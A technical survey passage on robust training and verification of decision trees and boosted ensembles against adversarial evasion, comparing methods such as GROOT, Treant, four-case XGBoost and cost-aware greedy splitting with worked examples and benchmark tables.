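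The attacker in most of this work has a uniform L-infinity budget ε, so every feature can rise or fall by up to ε.

### Rating a split before and after the attack

Ordinary training often rates splits by Gini impurity. For a group of training points with benign share p and malicious share q, the impurity is

G = 1 − p² − q².

A group's impurity is 0 if all its points belong to one class and 0.5 if two classes are evenly mixed. For each candidate split, the algorithm averages the impurities of the two sides, weighted by the number of points on each, and it chooses the split with the lowest average. The split gain is the impurity of the undivided group minus this average.

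Suppose six training points reach a node. On one feature, the benign points have values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.48, and the malicious points have values 0.52, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold at 0.50 separates them perfectly. But an attacker with a budget of 0.10 can raise the benign point at 0.48 above the threshold and lower the malicious point at 0.52 below it. Each side then has two points of one class and one of the other, so its impurity is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.444.

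A threshold at 0.34 is worse when there is no attacker. It puts two benign points on the left and leaves one benign point with the three malicious ones on the right, for a weighted impurity of (4/6) × 0.375 = 0.25. But no point lies within 0.10 of the threshold, so an attacker cannot increase that impurity.

| Threshold | Impurity, no attack | Correct, no attack | Uncertain set | Impurity under attack | Correct under attack |
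|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.444 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.34 | 0.25 | 5 of 6 | Empty | 0.25 | 5 of 6 |

Robust training selects a threshold of 0.34. A threshold of 0.66 has the same accuracy, but it misses the malicious point at 0.52, whereas 0.34 raises a false alarm on the benign point at 0.48. The two thresholds also have the same Gini impurity, which weights both mistakes equally.

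No model using this feature could get more than five of the six points right under attack. The attacker can move the points at 0.48 and 0.52 to the same value, and a model can give that value only one label. Some of the accuracy lost to robust training therefore comes from the data and the attacker's budget, and a better algorithm could not recover it.

In general, the uncertain set for a threshold η on feature j contains the training points whose value lies between η − ε and η + ε. Changes to other features don't matter, because the split tests only feature j. The robust gain is

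robust gain(j, η) = the minimum of gain(left, right) over all ways of sending the uncertain points left or right,

and training picks the feature and threshold with the largest robust gain.

With m uncertain points there are 2^m ways to send them, and the algorithm has to repeat the search for every threshold on every feature. Gini impurity depends only on how many points of each class end up on each side, so many of these assignments are equivalent. Boosted trees lack this shortcut. XGBoost rates a split by

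gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ,

where G_L and H_L are the sums, over the points on the left, of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score. G_R and H_R are the same sums for the right, and λ and γ penalise complex trees. Every point has its own derivatives, so it matters which points move as well as how many. Chen and colleagues describe the minimisation as an integer program that is NP-hard in general.

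### Four representative cases

For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues try only four assignments and keep the one with the lowest gain:

- S1: every uncertain point stays where it is.
- S2: all uncertain points go right.
- S3: all uncertain points go left.
- S4: the uncertain points on the left and right swap sides.

The approximation robust gain ≈ min{S1, S2, S3, S4} takes constant time per threshold and requires only a small change to XGBoost. For the threshold at 0.50 in the six-point example, the four impurities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.444. The swap gives the highest of these, 0.444, which is the true worst case.

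The approximation fails when the attacker does best by moving only some of the points. Suppose a node has two benign points far to the left of the threshold, two far to the right, and four malicious points just to the right of it. Moving two of the malicious points left gives an even mix on both sides, with an impurity of 0.5. The four cases always keep the malicious points together, so none has an impurity above 0.333, and training overrates the split. The approximation seems to fail often. Chen and colleagues, a different group at Columbia University, report in their paper on cost-aware training that their greedy search found a more damaging assignment than the four cases 93% of the time on average.

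### A closed form for Gini impurity

GROOT, the algorithm of Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, calculates the worst assignment from a formula. Let L0, R0 and I0 be the numbers of benign points that are certainly left, certainly right and uncertain, and let L1, R1 and I1 be the same for malicious points. If the attacker puts y uncertain benign points and x uncertain malicious points on the left, the worst-case impurity is

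the maximum of S(L0 + y, L1 + x, R0 + I0 − y, R1 + I1 − x) for 0 ≤ x ≤ I1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ I0,

where S is the weighted impurity of a split with those four counts. Vos and Verwer prove that this function is concave and that its maxima lie on a line. With N0 benign and N1 malicious points in total, the line is

(L0 + y)/N0 = (L1 + x)/N1.

On this line, the same share of each class is on the left, so a sample's side gives no information about its class. GROOT picks the point on the line closest to the original arrangement, since that moves the fewest samples, and rounds it to whole numbers. If the result is outside the allowed range, GROOT uses the nearest allowed values.

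In the eight-point example, half of the benign points are on the left, so the attacker must also put half of the malicious points there. The formula gives x = 2, which produces the impurity of 0.5 that the four cases miss. In the six-point example with a threshold at 0.50, the line requires x = y + 2, which is impossible with one uncertain point per class. GROOT then uses x = 1 and y = 0, the swap.

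GROOT also tries more thresholds than ordinary training. For each training point, it tries the point's value and that value plus and minus ε, because the uncertain set can change at each of these. After choosing a split, it sends the uncertain points to the sides the attacker would choose, so it chooses later splits using the attacked data. Users can specify that only malicious points move, or that only a fraction of attackers attempt evasion. As in ordinary training, the running time grows as n log n, where n is the number of training points.

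The attack that maximises impurity can cause fewer errors than another attack would. Suppose the tree in the eight-point example labels the left leaf benign and the right leaf malicious. GROOT's attacker moves two malicious points and causes four errors, two on each side. A real attacker who knows the labels would move all four malicious points and cause six errors. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* that optimising the worst-case Gini impurity is equivalent to minimising a lower bound on the tree's squared loss under attack. The true loss can therefore be higher than the quantity that training reduces.

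### Minimising the loss under attack

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, by Andriushchenko and Hein, considers the loss of the whole ensemble instead of the purity of one split. Let y be +1 for a malicious point and −1 for a benign one, and let F be the ensemble's score. A loss such as exp(−yF) falls as yF rises, so the worst loss within the budget occurs where yF is lowest.

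For an ensemble of stumps, which have one test each, this minimum splits into one small problem per feature:

min yF(x + δ) = Σ_k min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of y × (the sum of the stumps that test feature k).

Training can minimise the exact worst-case loss. For each feature and threshold, it finds the two leaf values of the new stump that minimise this loss summed over the training points. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global. The time per feature grows as n² T log T for n training points and T stumps.

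For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree bound, which lets every tree f_t return its worst reachable leaf. With a new tree f added, the worst-case loss of a training point is at most

L( Σ_t min y f_t(x + δ) + min y f(x + δ) ).

The algorithm grows each new tree f greedily to reduce the total of these bounds, then prunes it. Pruning ensures that f lowers the bound on the training set, which greedy splitting alone would not guarantee. The time per feature scales as n².

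Training on the bound can penalise points that are already safe. In the three-tree ensemble with a budget of 0.20, the example file's score cannot fall below 0.1, which corresponds to an exponential loss of 0.90. The tree-by-tree bound on the score is −1.1, so training would use a loss of 3.0 instead. However, training on the bound seems to produce ensembles for which the bound is tight. On eight datasets, it overestimated the share of misclassified or evadable samples by at most 0.5 percentage points for the robust trees, compared with up to 10.4 points for ordinary ones. For stumps, which can also be trained on the exact loss, training on the bound gave similar robustness and was about four times as fast.

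*Treant* (2019) minimises the loss under attack for a single tree. At each step it picks the split t that minimises

Σ over training points (x, y) of the maximum of ℓ(t(z), y) over all z that the attacker can make from x.

TREANT accepts more flexible descriptions of the attacker but runs a numerical solver at every split. Vos and Verwer found it about a hundred times slower than GROOT.

### Counting errors across the whole tree

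Guo and colleagues replace the smooth loss with a count of errors, known as the 0-1 loss. A training point counts as an error if the attacker can move it into any leaf with the wrong label:

errors = Σ_i max over leaves j of [leaf j has the wrong label for point i] × [point i can reach leaf j],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Before splitting a leaf, the algorithm checks which points can already reach a wrong label elsewhere in the tree, since splitting this leaf cannot prevent those errors. It then picks the feature, threshold and two labels that give the fewest total errors, and makes the split only if the total falls. To do this quickly, it keeps a running count of the wrongly labelled leaves within reach of each point. The running time grows as n log n.

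In the six-point example, the undivided node makes three errors. A split at 0.50 would reduce them to two and a split at 0.34 to one, so the algorithm picks 0.34. Adding a second split at 0.50 inside the right-hand leaf would classify every point correctly if there were no attack. Under attack, the tree would make two errors because the malicious point at 0.52 could move into a benign leaf, so the algorithm rejects the second split.

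The number of training errors under attack can therefore only fall as the tree grows. Guo and colleagues report that it can rise during training with methods that lack this guarantee. The search is still greedy, so it can stop too early if an improvement requires two splits together.

They also use these trees for boosting. If tree t has a weighted error rate e_t under attack, the share of training points that the ensemble gets wrong under attack is at most

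exp(−2 Σ_t (½ − e_t)²).

If every tree had an error rate of 40%, the bound would be 13.5% after 100 trees and 0.25% after 300. The bound cannot keep falling toward zero when some errors are unavoidable. In the six-point example, one point in six is always misclassified under attack, so the trees' weighted error rates would have to approach 50%.

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees* removes the greedy search as well. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) chooses all the splits and labels of a tree of limited depth together. Counting errors makes this possible because the attacker's maximum turns into ordinary constraints. One way to write the problem is

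minimise Σ_i e_i, where e_i ≥ r_ij + w_ij − 1 for every point i and leaf j.

Here r_ij equals 1 if point i can reach leaf j, w_ij equals 1 if that leaf has the wrong label for the point, and e_i records an error on point i. The problem can be given to a MILP solver or to a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies as many logical clauses as possible. If the solver finishes, it returns a tree with the fewest possible training errors under attack for that depth. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of training points, and the method produces only a single tree, not an ensemble.

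### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What training optimises | Guarantee on the training data | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cases | Approximate worst-case gain | None | n log n |
| GROOT | Worst-case Gini impurity | None | n log n |
| Robust boosted stumps | Worst-case loss | Exact loss | n² |
| Robust boosted trees | Upper bound on worst-case loss | Loss no higher than the bound | n² |
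| Treant | Worst-case loss of one tree | Control of the loss under attack | n² |
| Error-count trees | Errors under attack | Exact count, never rising | n log n |
| Error-count boosting | Upper bound on worst-case loss | Errors no higher than the bound | n log n |
| Optimal robust trees | Errors under attack | Fewest errors for the depth, if solved | Exponential |

None of these guarantees applies to a file outside the training set. A defender still has to run a verifier to find that file's r* or a certified radius. The verifier's result is equally valid for a model trained without any guarantee, such as a GROOT forest. The four-case method and GROOT tend to raise r*, but their training criteria don't ensure this.

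### Gains in r* and verified accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary XGBoost models with models trained on the four cases. For five binary tasks, they used the MILP to compute the exact r* in L-infinity distance, only for correctly classified samples.

| Dataset | Trees | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Mean r*, ordinary | Mean r*, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
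| diabetes | 20 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| cod-rna | 80 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The mean r* rose on every task. It became almost five times as large on the two digits, with hardly any loss of accuracy, but on cod-rna it rose by only 59% and accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Three of the five robust models also had deeper trees than the ordinary models.

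Some samples can remain easy to flip even when the mean rises, so verified accuracy at a fixed budget is a stricter test. Andriushchenko and Hein ran this comparison for boosted trees of depth 4, again with an exact solver. Their adversarial training used evasions from Cube, the attack for tree ensembles, and measured distance in L-infinity.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four cases | Loss bound |
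|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 9.3% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 against roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
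| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

Training on the loss bound gave the highest verified accuracy on all eight tasks. On the task with the 100 limit and roadworks signs, the four-case method and adversarial training both produced models that were less robust than the ordinary one, which shows why a guarantee can matter. However, training on the loss bound lowered accuracy without an attack from 77.3% to 72.7% on diabetes and from 96.6% to 93.1% on cod-rna.

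Much of the improvement on digits comes from where the models' thresholds lie. More than 80% of MNIST pixels have a value of exactly 0 or 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push a pixel at 0 across any threshold below 0.3, and a pixel at 1 across any threshold above 0.7. The model trained on the loss bound almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7, while the ordinary and adversarially trained models often split close to 0 or 1.

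### Comparing single trees

Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets with a budget of 0.1. Ordinary trees had an average verified accuracy of about 56%, compared with 75% for the four-case method and 77% for both GROOT and Treant. The four-case method and GROOT had similar running times, since both ran in the same Python code. On two of the datasets, ordinary trees were as robust as any of the others. The useful features there had large gaps between their values, so the attacker could not move samples across the ordinary thresholds.

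Guo and colleagues used 18 datasets with budgets from 0.01 to 0.4 and let most of the trees grow to any depth.

| Method | Average verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 29.2% |
| Robust information gain | 65.3% |
| GROOT | 72.3% |
| Optimal robust tree, depth 4, 30-minute limit | 73.4% |
| Single tree trained on the loss bound | 75.0% |
| Error-count tree | 78.0% |

Treant finished within 12 hours on only five of the datasets, so it has no average. The error-count tree was significantly better than GROOT on 15 datasets and tied with it on three.

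The "optimal" trees rank below two greedy methods because their depth was limited to 4 and the solver, which started from GROOT's tree, had only 30 minutes. They came much closer on small datasets. On ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, they reached 79.0%, compared with 79.5% for the error-count tree and 78.3% for GROOT. The greedy methods seem to lose little there, but the comparison cannot show how far they are from the optimum on larger datasets.

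Each of these papers ranks its own method first or joint first. Their averages cannot be combined into one ranking because the budgets, depths and datasets differ.

### An independent study of training and verification time

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos compared eight kinds of tree ensemble, none of them their own. The six datasets ranged from 178 wine samples to 10,000-row extracts of larger collections. Each method had up to 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification.

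The attack budget for each dataset was set by a search instead of being taken from earlier papers. The search looked for the budget at which an attacker could flip about 10% of the samples that an ordinary random forest had classified correctly. The resulting budgets ranged from 0.00015 for payment fraud to 0.06 for German credit records. The search needs many calls to an exact verifier. On the datasets that were hard to verify, using a tenth as many trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. The number of trees had little effect on the budget found, but depth mattered more because deeper forests were usually easier to evade on the larger datasets.

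Next they tuned every model for two goals, accuracy without an attack and verified accuracy at the chosen budget. They also tuned the training budget, so it could differ from the test budget. This is fairer to each method than fixing the training budget, and the tuning also covers the robustness of ordinary forests. The table shows median verified accuracy and training time over seven repetitions for three of the datasets. Training time covers only the final model, not the tuning.

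| Method | Fraud | Ionosphere | German credit | Training time, fraud | Training time, ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 10% | 83% | 70% | 0.32 s | 0.15 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 3% | 80% | 66% | 2.2 s | 0.19 s |
| GROOT forest | 76% | 92% | 69% | 2.5 s | 0.53 s |
| Four-case forest | 73% | 88% | 71% | 2.2 s | 0.28 s |
| Four-case boosted trees | 41% | 80% | 70% | 3.1 s | 0.29 s |
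| Boosting on the loss bound | 78% | 90% | 72% | 47 min | 36 s |
| Treant forest | Did not finish | 88% | 66% | Did not finish | 48 min |
| Forest trained on noisy data | No result | 88% | 50% | No result | 0.33 s |

GROOT forests and boosting on the loss bound were the most robust overall, with four-case forests and Treant forests close behind. The two fast forest methods gave the most robustness for their training time. No method was clearly the most accurate without an attack, although ordinary boosting was usually among the least accurate.

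The advantage of robust training depended heavily on the dataset. On the fraud data, both the ordinary forest and the GROOT forest were 77% accurate without an attack, but their verified accuracies were 10% and 76%. On the German credit data, the tuned ordinary forest was about as robust as the specialised ones. Under the rule for setting the budget, an ordinary forest should have lost about a tenth of its accuracy, but the one on the fraud data lost almost nine tenths. The choice of forest used to set the budget probably matters a lot.

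Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the more common class, because an attack can't change a constant prediction. They suspect some of the ordinary boosted models did this on the fraud data. The robust models are worth checking for the same problem, since boosting on the loss bound was 78% accurate on that data both with and without an attack. A malware detector that called almost every file malicious would also be hard to evade, but its false alarms would make it useless.

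Gerlach and colleagues conclude that four-case boosting did not improve robustness, and they could not explain why. But in their own results, its median verified accuracy was higher than that of ordinary boosting on five of the six datasets and the same on ionosphere. It still did much worse than the robust forests on the fraud data.

The study ran the 2016 MILP formulation with SCIP, an open-source solver, and verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds. Within one dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. In a separate test of ordinary forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, verification time grew roughly exponentially with both the number of trees and their depth.

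The methods that were quick to train were often slow to verify. GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Boosting on the loss bound took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, and Treant on ionosphere took as little as a thousandth as long. In most cases, the quick verification did not make up for the slow training. The models also differed in size after tuning, so the study could not separate the effect of the training method from that of model size.

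Verification time also matters during tuning, because the search measures each candidate model's robustness before choosing the next one. Gerlach and colleagues limited this time by verifying candidates only on the validation set, a small subsample of the data. They suggest using faster bounds, such as the multi-level method, during tuning, which would leave the exact solver for the final model.

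## Training against an attacker's cost model

Robust split criteria usually assume that an attacker can raise or lower every feature by up to the same amount ε, but malware authors can change some features more easily in one direction than the other. Adding unused libraries to a program's import table is easy, while removing a library that the program calls breaks it. With signatures, removal is the easy direction, because an author can strip one from a file but cannot add a valid one from Microsoft. A model trained with a budget of 0.10 in both directions therefore loses accuracy by resisting changes that no attacker can make, and remains vulnerable to larger changes that attackers can make easily.

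A uniform budget of 0.10 reduces accuracy on the six training points from the discussion of robust splits, because one point of each class could cross the threshold at 0.50. Suppose instead that the feature is an import count, that malware authors can only raise it, and that benign developers do not attack. The malicious points then stay above 0.50, and the threshold classifies all six points correctly under attack.

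Two training methods take such differences into account. Treant assigns a cost to each kind of change and gives the attacker a total budget. The cost-aware method of Chen and colleagues at Columbia University limits how far each feature can increase and how far it can decrease, but sets no limit on the total change.

### Rules, prices and a total budget

*Treant* describes the attacker by a set of rewriting rules and a budget K. A rule has the form

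[a, b] → [δ_l, δ_u], for feature f at cost k.

Each rule lets the attacker add any amount from δ_l to δ_u to feature f if its value is between a and b, using k units of the attacker's budget. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. In an experiment on wine quality, for example, one rule raises an alcohol level below 11% by 0.5 and uses 20 units of the budget. A feature with no rule cannot change, and a feature whose rules allow only positive amounts cannot decrease.

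For the file at (0.30, 0.80), suppose that adding imports raises x1 by up to 0.15 for one unit of budget, and that padding a section with predictable bytes lowers x2 by up to 0.10 for two units. The attacker cannot lower x1, so evading the three-tree ensemble requires raising x1 above 0.40 and lowering x2 to 0.50 or less. This takes one addition of imports and three rounds of padding, or 7 units. A budget of 6 is enough for either change but not both. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.1, so the file is robust to this attacker.

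Treant grows a tree to minimise its loss under attack. For each candidate split, it sorts the training points into those that always go left, those that always go right and the uncertain set. It then chooses the two leaf values, v_L and v_R, that minimise

Σ over left points of ℓ(v_L, y) + Σ over right points of ℓ(v_R, y) + Σ over uncertain points of max{ℓ(v_L, y), ℓ(v_R, y)}.

If the loss ℓ is convex, this sum is also convex, so a numerical solver can find the best leaf values without trying all 2^m ways to send m uncertain points left or right. Once Treant has chosen a split, it sends each uncertain point to the side where the loss is larger.

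### Constraints passed down the tree

A later split can undo this work by giving the attacker a better option elsewhere in the tree. *Treant* illustrates the problem with seven training points whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, using squared error as the loss. The attacker can push only the point with target 0 across the first threshold, from left to right.

| Tree | Leaf values | Loss under attack |
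|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| Robust split | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Robust split, then an unconstrained split on the right | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Robust split, then a constrained split on the right | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

Without an attack, the ordinary split has a loss of only 2. The robust split is chosen assuming that the attacked point lands on the right. Splitting the right side again puts this point in a leaf with one of the points whose target is 2, and the best value for that leaf is 1. This would reduce the loss on the right from 3.2 to 2 if the attacked point still landed there. But its loss there is now only 1, so the attacker leaves it on the left, where its loss is 2.25, and the total rises from 3.7 to 3.75.

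Treant prevents this by attaching constraints to the attacked point. The point's loss on the right must stay at 2.25 or more, so the new leaf there needs a value of at least 1.5. If the left side grows later, the point's loss there must not exceed 2.25. The attacker then has no reason to send the point left instead, and the total loss falls to 3. Treant passes these constraints down to every new leaf that the point can reach, and it adds more whenever an attack crosses a new threshold. The constraints rule out some trees that would be more accurate without an attack.

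For each training point, the algorithm also records how much of the budget the attacker has spent to bring it to its current node. Only the rest is available for later splits. The record contains the cost of earlier changes but not their size, so if the attacker can alter a feature, Treant tests it at most once on any path.

This procedure trains one tree, and a random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. With a convex loss, the forest's loss under attack cannot exceed the average of its trees' losses under attack on the same data, because the attacker must use the same changed input against every tree. The forest may be more robust than this bound guarantees, but Treant doesn't coordinate the trees' training to achieve that.

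*Treant* uses three non-security datasets in its experiments. The table gives the AUC under attack at the smallest and largest budgets. Each model was trained with the same budget used to attack it, and the attacks came from an exhaustive search.

| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial boosting | Four cases | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census income | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
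| Wine quality | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine quality | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit default | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant made a large difference against strong attackers but little against weak ones, and it was slightly less accurate when there was no attack. Treant forests trained for a smaller budget than the attacker's were almost as robust as those trained for the correct budget, which helps a defender who can only guess the budget.

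The four-case method did worst in every row. In the L-infinity tests of Andriushchenko and Hein, it beat adversarial training on six of eight tasks. The ranking of training methods therefore seems to depend on the kind of attacker. The adversarial boosting here was also stronger than the original because it trained on the worst evasions from an exhaustive search instead of those from a fast attack.

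Treant's main weakness is its running time, which according to Vos and Verwer doubles with every additional rule in the worst case. Thirty rules would multiply the work by about a billion, and a detector with EMBER's features could need thousands. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Treant mostly timed out on the three larger datasets, including a malware-prediction dataset from Microsoft.

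### Certifying a tree by program analysis

New samples still need their own certificates, and listing every sequence of rules quickly becomes too slow. In *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020) instead turn the attacker and the tree into a short program. The attacker is a loop that can stop at any time. Each pass picks a rule at random, checks that the feature's value and the remaining budget allow it, applies the change and subtracts the cost. The tree is a set of nested "if" statements.

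Their tool, TreeCert, analyses this program without running it on individual attacks. Like Silva, it uses abstract interpretation, but it describes the possible inputs by linear inequalities instead of boxes. These inequalities can link several features, so they can represent a shared budget.

The file at (0.30, 0.80) shows how such a proof works. The three trees can be rewritten as one tree whose leaves are the nine regions found by enumeration. If the attacker uses the import rule n1 times and the padding rule n2 times, then

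x1 ≤ 0.30 + 0.15·n1, x2 ≥ 0.80 − 0.10·n2, and n1 + 2·n2 ≤ 6.

One benign region needs x1 above 0.40, which requires n1 to be more than 0.66, and x2 at 0.50 or lower, which requires n2 to be at least 3. Together these changes cost more than 6.66 units, which exceeds the budget. The other benign region requires lowering x1, which no rule allows. The attacker cannot reach either region, which proves that the file is robust.

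TreeCert analyses the attacker once and reuses the inequalities for every test sample. It never misses an attack, but it can report one that does not exist. On long loops, the analysis may have to drop the budget inequality to finish, which makes the result more pessimistic.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the tool on ordinary trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The results below are for the largest budgets for which they also computed the exact error.

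| Dataset | Budget | Error, no attack | Exact error under attack | TreeCert's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80 | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| House prices | 40 | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 60 | 24% | 38% | 40% |

The bound was never more than 2 percentage points above the exact error. On the wine data, the verified accuracy was 60%. TreeCert always finished within an hour. On the census data, the running time of exhaustive enumeration about tripled with each step up in the budget and exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100.

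The method would work equally well on trees grown by Treant, but Calzavara and colleagues did not test any. They left ensembles to future work. They consider translating ensembles straightforward, but the analysis would have to follow many more combinations of leaves, and they did not measure how precise or fast it would be.

### Separate room to rise and to fall

Chen and colleagues avoid rules altogether. A security expert ranks the features by how costly they are to change, and considers five factors.

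| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Economic cost | Registering a new domain name is cheaper than renting a new server |
| Functionality | A website that mines cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers needs its hashing function |
| Suspiciousness | An account that posts more than 99% of users is easy to notice |
| Direction | Adding redundant libraries to malware is easier than removing useful ones |
| Starting point | An attacker who starts from a benign file has to make different changes from one who starts from malware |

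The expert then assigns each feature one cost category for increases and another for decreases: negligible, low, medium or high. Each category has a number that sets how far a feature may move, as a share of its largest value, with more room for cheaper changes. The result is a box around each training point. Feature j may take any value in

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

where l_j is the room to fall and h_j the room to rise.

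Suppose the cost model assumes that an attacker can easily raise the import count (x1), by up to 0.30, but would find it too hard to lower at all. Lowering the section entropy (x2) is moderately hard, so the model allows a drop of up to 0.20. For the file at (0.30, 0.80), x1 can reach 0.60 and x2 can drop to 0.60. Trees 1 and 3 can each fall to −0.2, but tree 2 stays at +0.5 because its other leaf requires fewer imports. The lowest reachable score is 0.1, so the file is certified.

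The same file could not be certified under a uniform L-infinity budget of 0.30, which permits the evasion at (0.25, 0.50). The box also makes the proof easier, because x1 can only rise and the tree-by-tree bound is therefore exact. The bound was loose under a uniform budget because x1 could move both ways. But the certificate depends on the expert's estimates. If entropy could in fact fall by 0.30, the attacker could add imports, reach (0.45, 0.50) and evade with a score of −0.3.

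The box can also depend on the training point. In one example from Chen and colleagues, benign points do not move. Malicious points that the model scores above 0.9 can only increase in value, and other malicious points can change by up to 10% of their value in either direction. For a split threshold of 0.50, the uncertain set contains the high-scoring malicious points below 0.50 and the other malicious points between about 0.455 and 0.556.

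### Assigning uncertain points one at a time

For a fixed box, the uncertain set of a threshold η contains the points between η − h_j and η + l_j. Chen and colleagues use a greedy search for the worst way to divide them:

1. Place the points that cannot cross the threshold on their own sides.
2. Take the next uncertain point and compute the split's score with the point on the left, then with the point on the right.
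3. Put the point on the side that gives the worse score, and repeat until none are left.

The score can be Gini impurity, entropy or the loss that XGBoost uses, so the same procedure works for random forests and boosted trees.

An example with two benign points on each side and four uncertain malicious points shows how the algorithm improves on the four-case method. The first malicious point would raise impurity equally on either side, and the algorithm puts it on the right. The second goes left, because that gives an impurity of 0.444, compared with 0.333 on the right. The third is another tie and goes right, and the fourth goes left. Each side ends up with two benign and two malicious points, which is the worst case and one that the four-case method misses.

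Chen and colleagues compared the two searches on every split they evaluated while training on four benchmarks.

| Dataset | Splits | Greedy worse for the defender | Equal | Four cases worse for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 3,047 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| cod-rna | 35,597 | 94.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| ijcnn1 | 424,825 | 90.3% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 796,264 | 88.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

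For training, finding an attack that is worse for the defender is better, so the greedy search did better on 88% to 99.7% of splits. It made mistakes on the others, so it can't guarantee finding the worst case. For Gini impurity, the closed form in Vos and Verwer's GROOT is safer. GROOT also lets users set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, including no limit in one direction. The greedy search, however, also handles the loss functions of boosted trees.

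### Results with a uniform budget

Chen and colleagues first compared the two methods with a uniform L-infinity budget because the four-case method cannot use cost information. These results therefore measure the greedy search, not the value of modelling costs. In each table cell, the boosted-tree numbers follow the order in the column heading.

| Dataset | Training budget: four cases / greedy | Accuracy: ordinary / four cases / greedy | Mean r*: ordinary / four cases / greedy |
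|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.30 / 0.30 | 97.8% / 96.4% / 99.3% | 0.219 / 0.329 / 0.441 |
| cod-rna | 0.20 / 0.035 | 96.5% / 88.1% / 89.6% | 0.034 / 0.056 / 0.066 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 97.9% / 96.0% / 93.7% | 0.027 / 0.033 / 0.046 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 99.3% / 99.3% / 98.6% | 0.061 / 0.313 / 0.332 |

On average, r* was 2.78 times that of ordinary boosting and 1.25 times that of the four-case method. The gain over ordinary boosting is clear on all four datasets, but the gain over the four-case method is less certain.

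Chen and colleagues trained the methods with very different budgets on cod-rna and ijcnn1. They kept the published budget of 0.20 for the four-case method but searched for the budget that made their own method most accurate. A budget of 0.20 is several times the r* that any model reached on these datasets, and it may have hurt the four-case models. When they trained four-case random forests on cod-rna, the best validation accuracy was 79.5% with a budget of 0.20 and 91% with 0.03.

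The gains on the two datasets with equal budgets are 34% and 6%. The 34% gain, on breast-cancer, may be too high. The paper that introduced the four-case method reported a mean r* of 0.406 on that dataset, and relative to that baseline the gain would be about 8%. Both papers measured r* on small samples of the dataset, so neither measurement is precise.

Both methods used the same budget for the random forests. Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 1.7 times over the four-case method, but their four ratios average about 1.48. The largest, 2.07, comes from ijcnn1, where the greedy forest has an AUC of only 0.749 and its predictions may be hard to flip mainly because it rarely predicts the positive class. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 1.28, close to the figure for boosted trees.

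Some of the robustness came with more false alarms. On cod-rna, the false-positive rate of the boosted trees was 2.6% with ordinary training, 4.4% with the four-case method and 7.4% with the greedy search. On the digits, the rate rose from 0.6% to 1.7%.

### Pricing an evasion

An L-infinity distance says little about a model trained on unequal costs. Chen and colleagues therefore change the objective of the MILP that finds the nearest evasion, and have the solver minimise

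Σ_j [ w_j × (rise in feature j) + w′_j × (fall in feature j) ],

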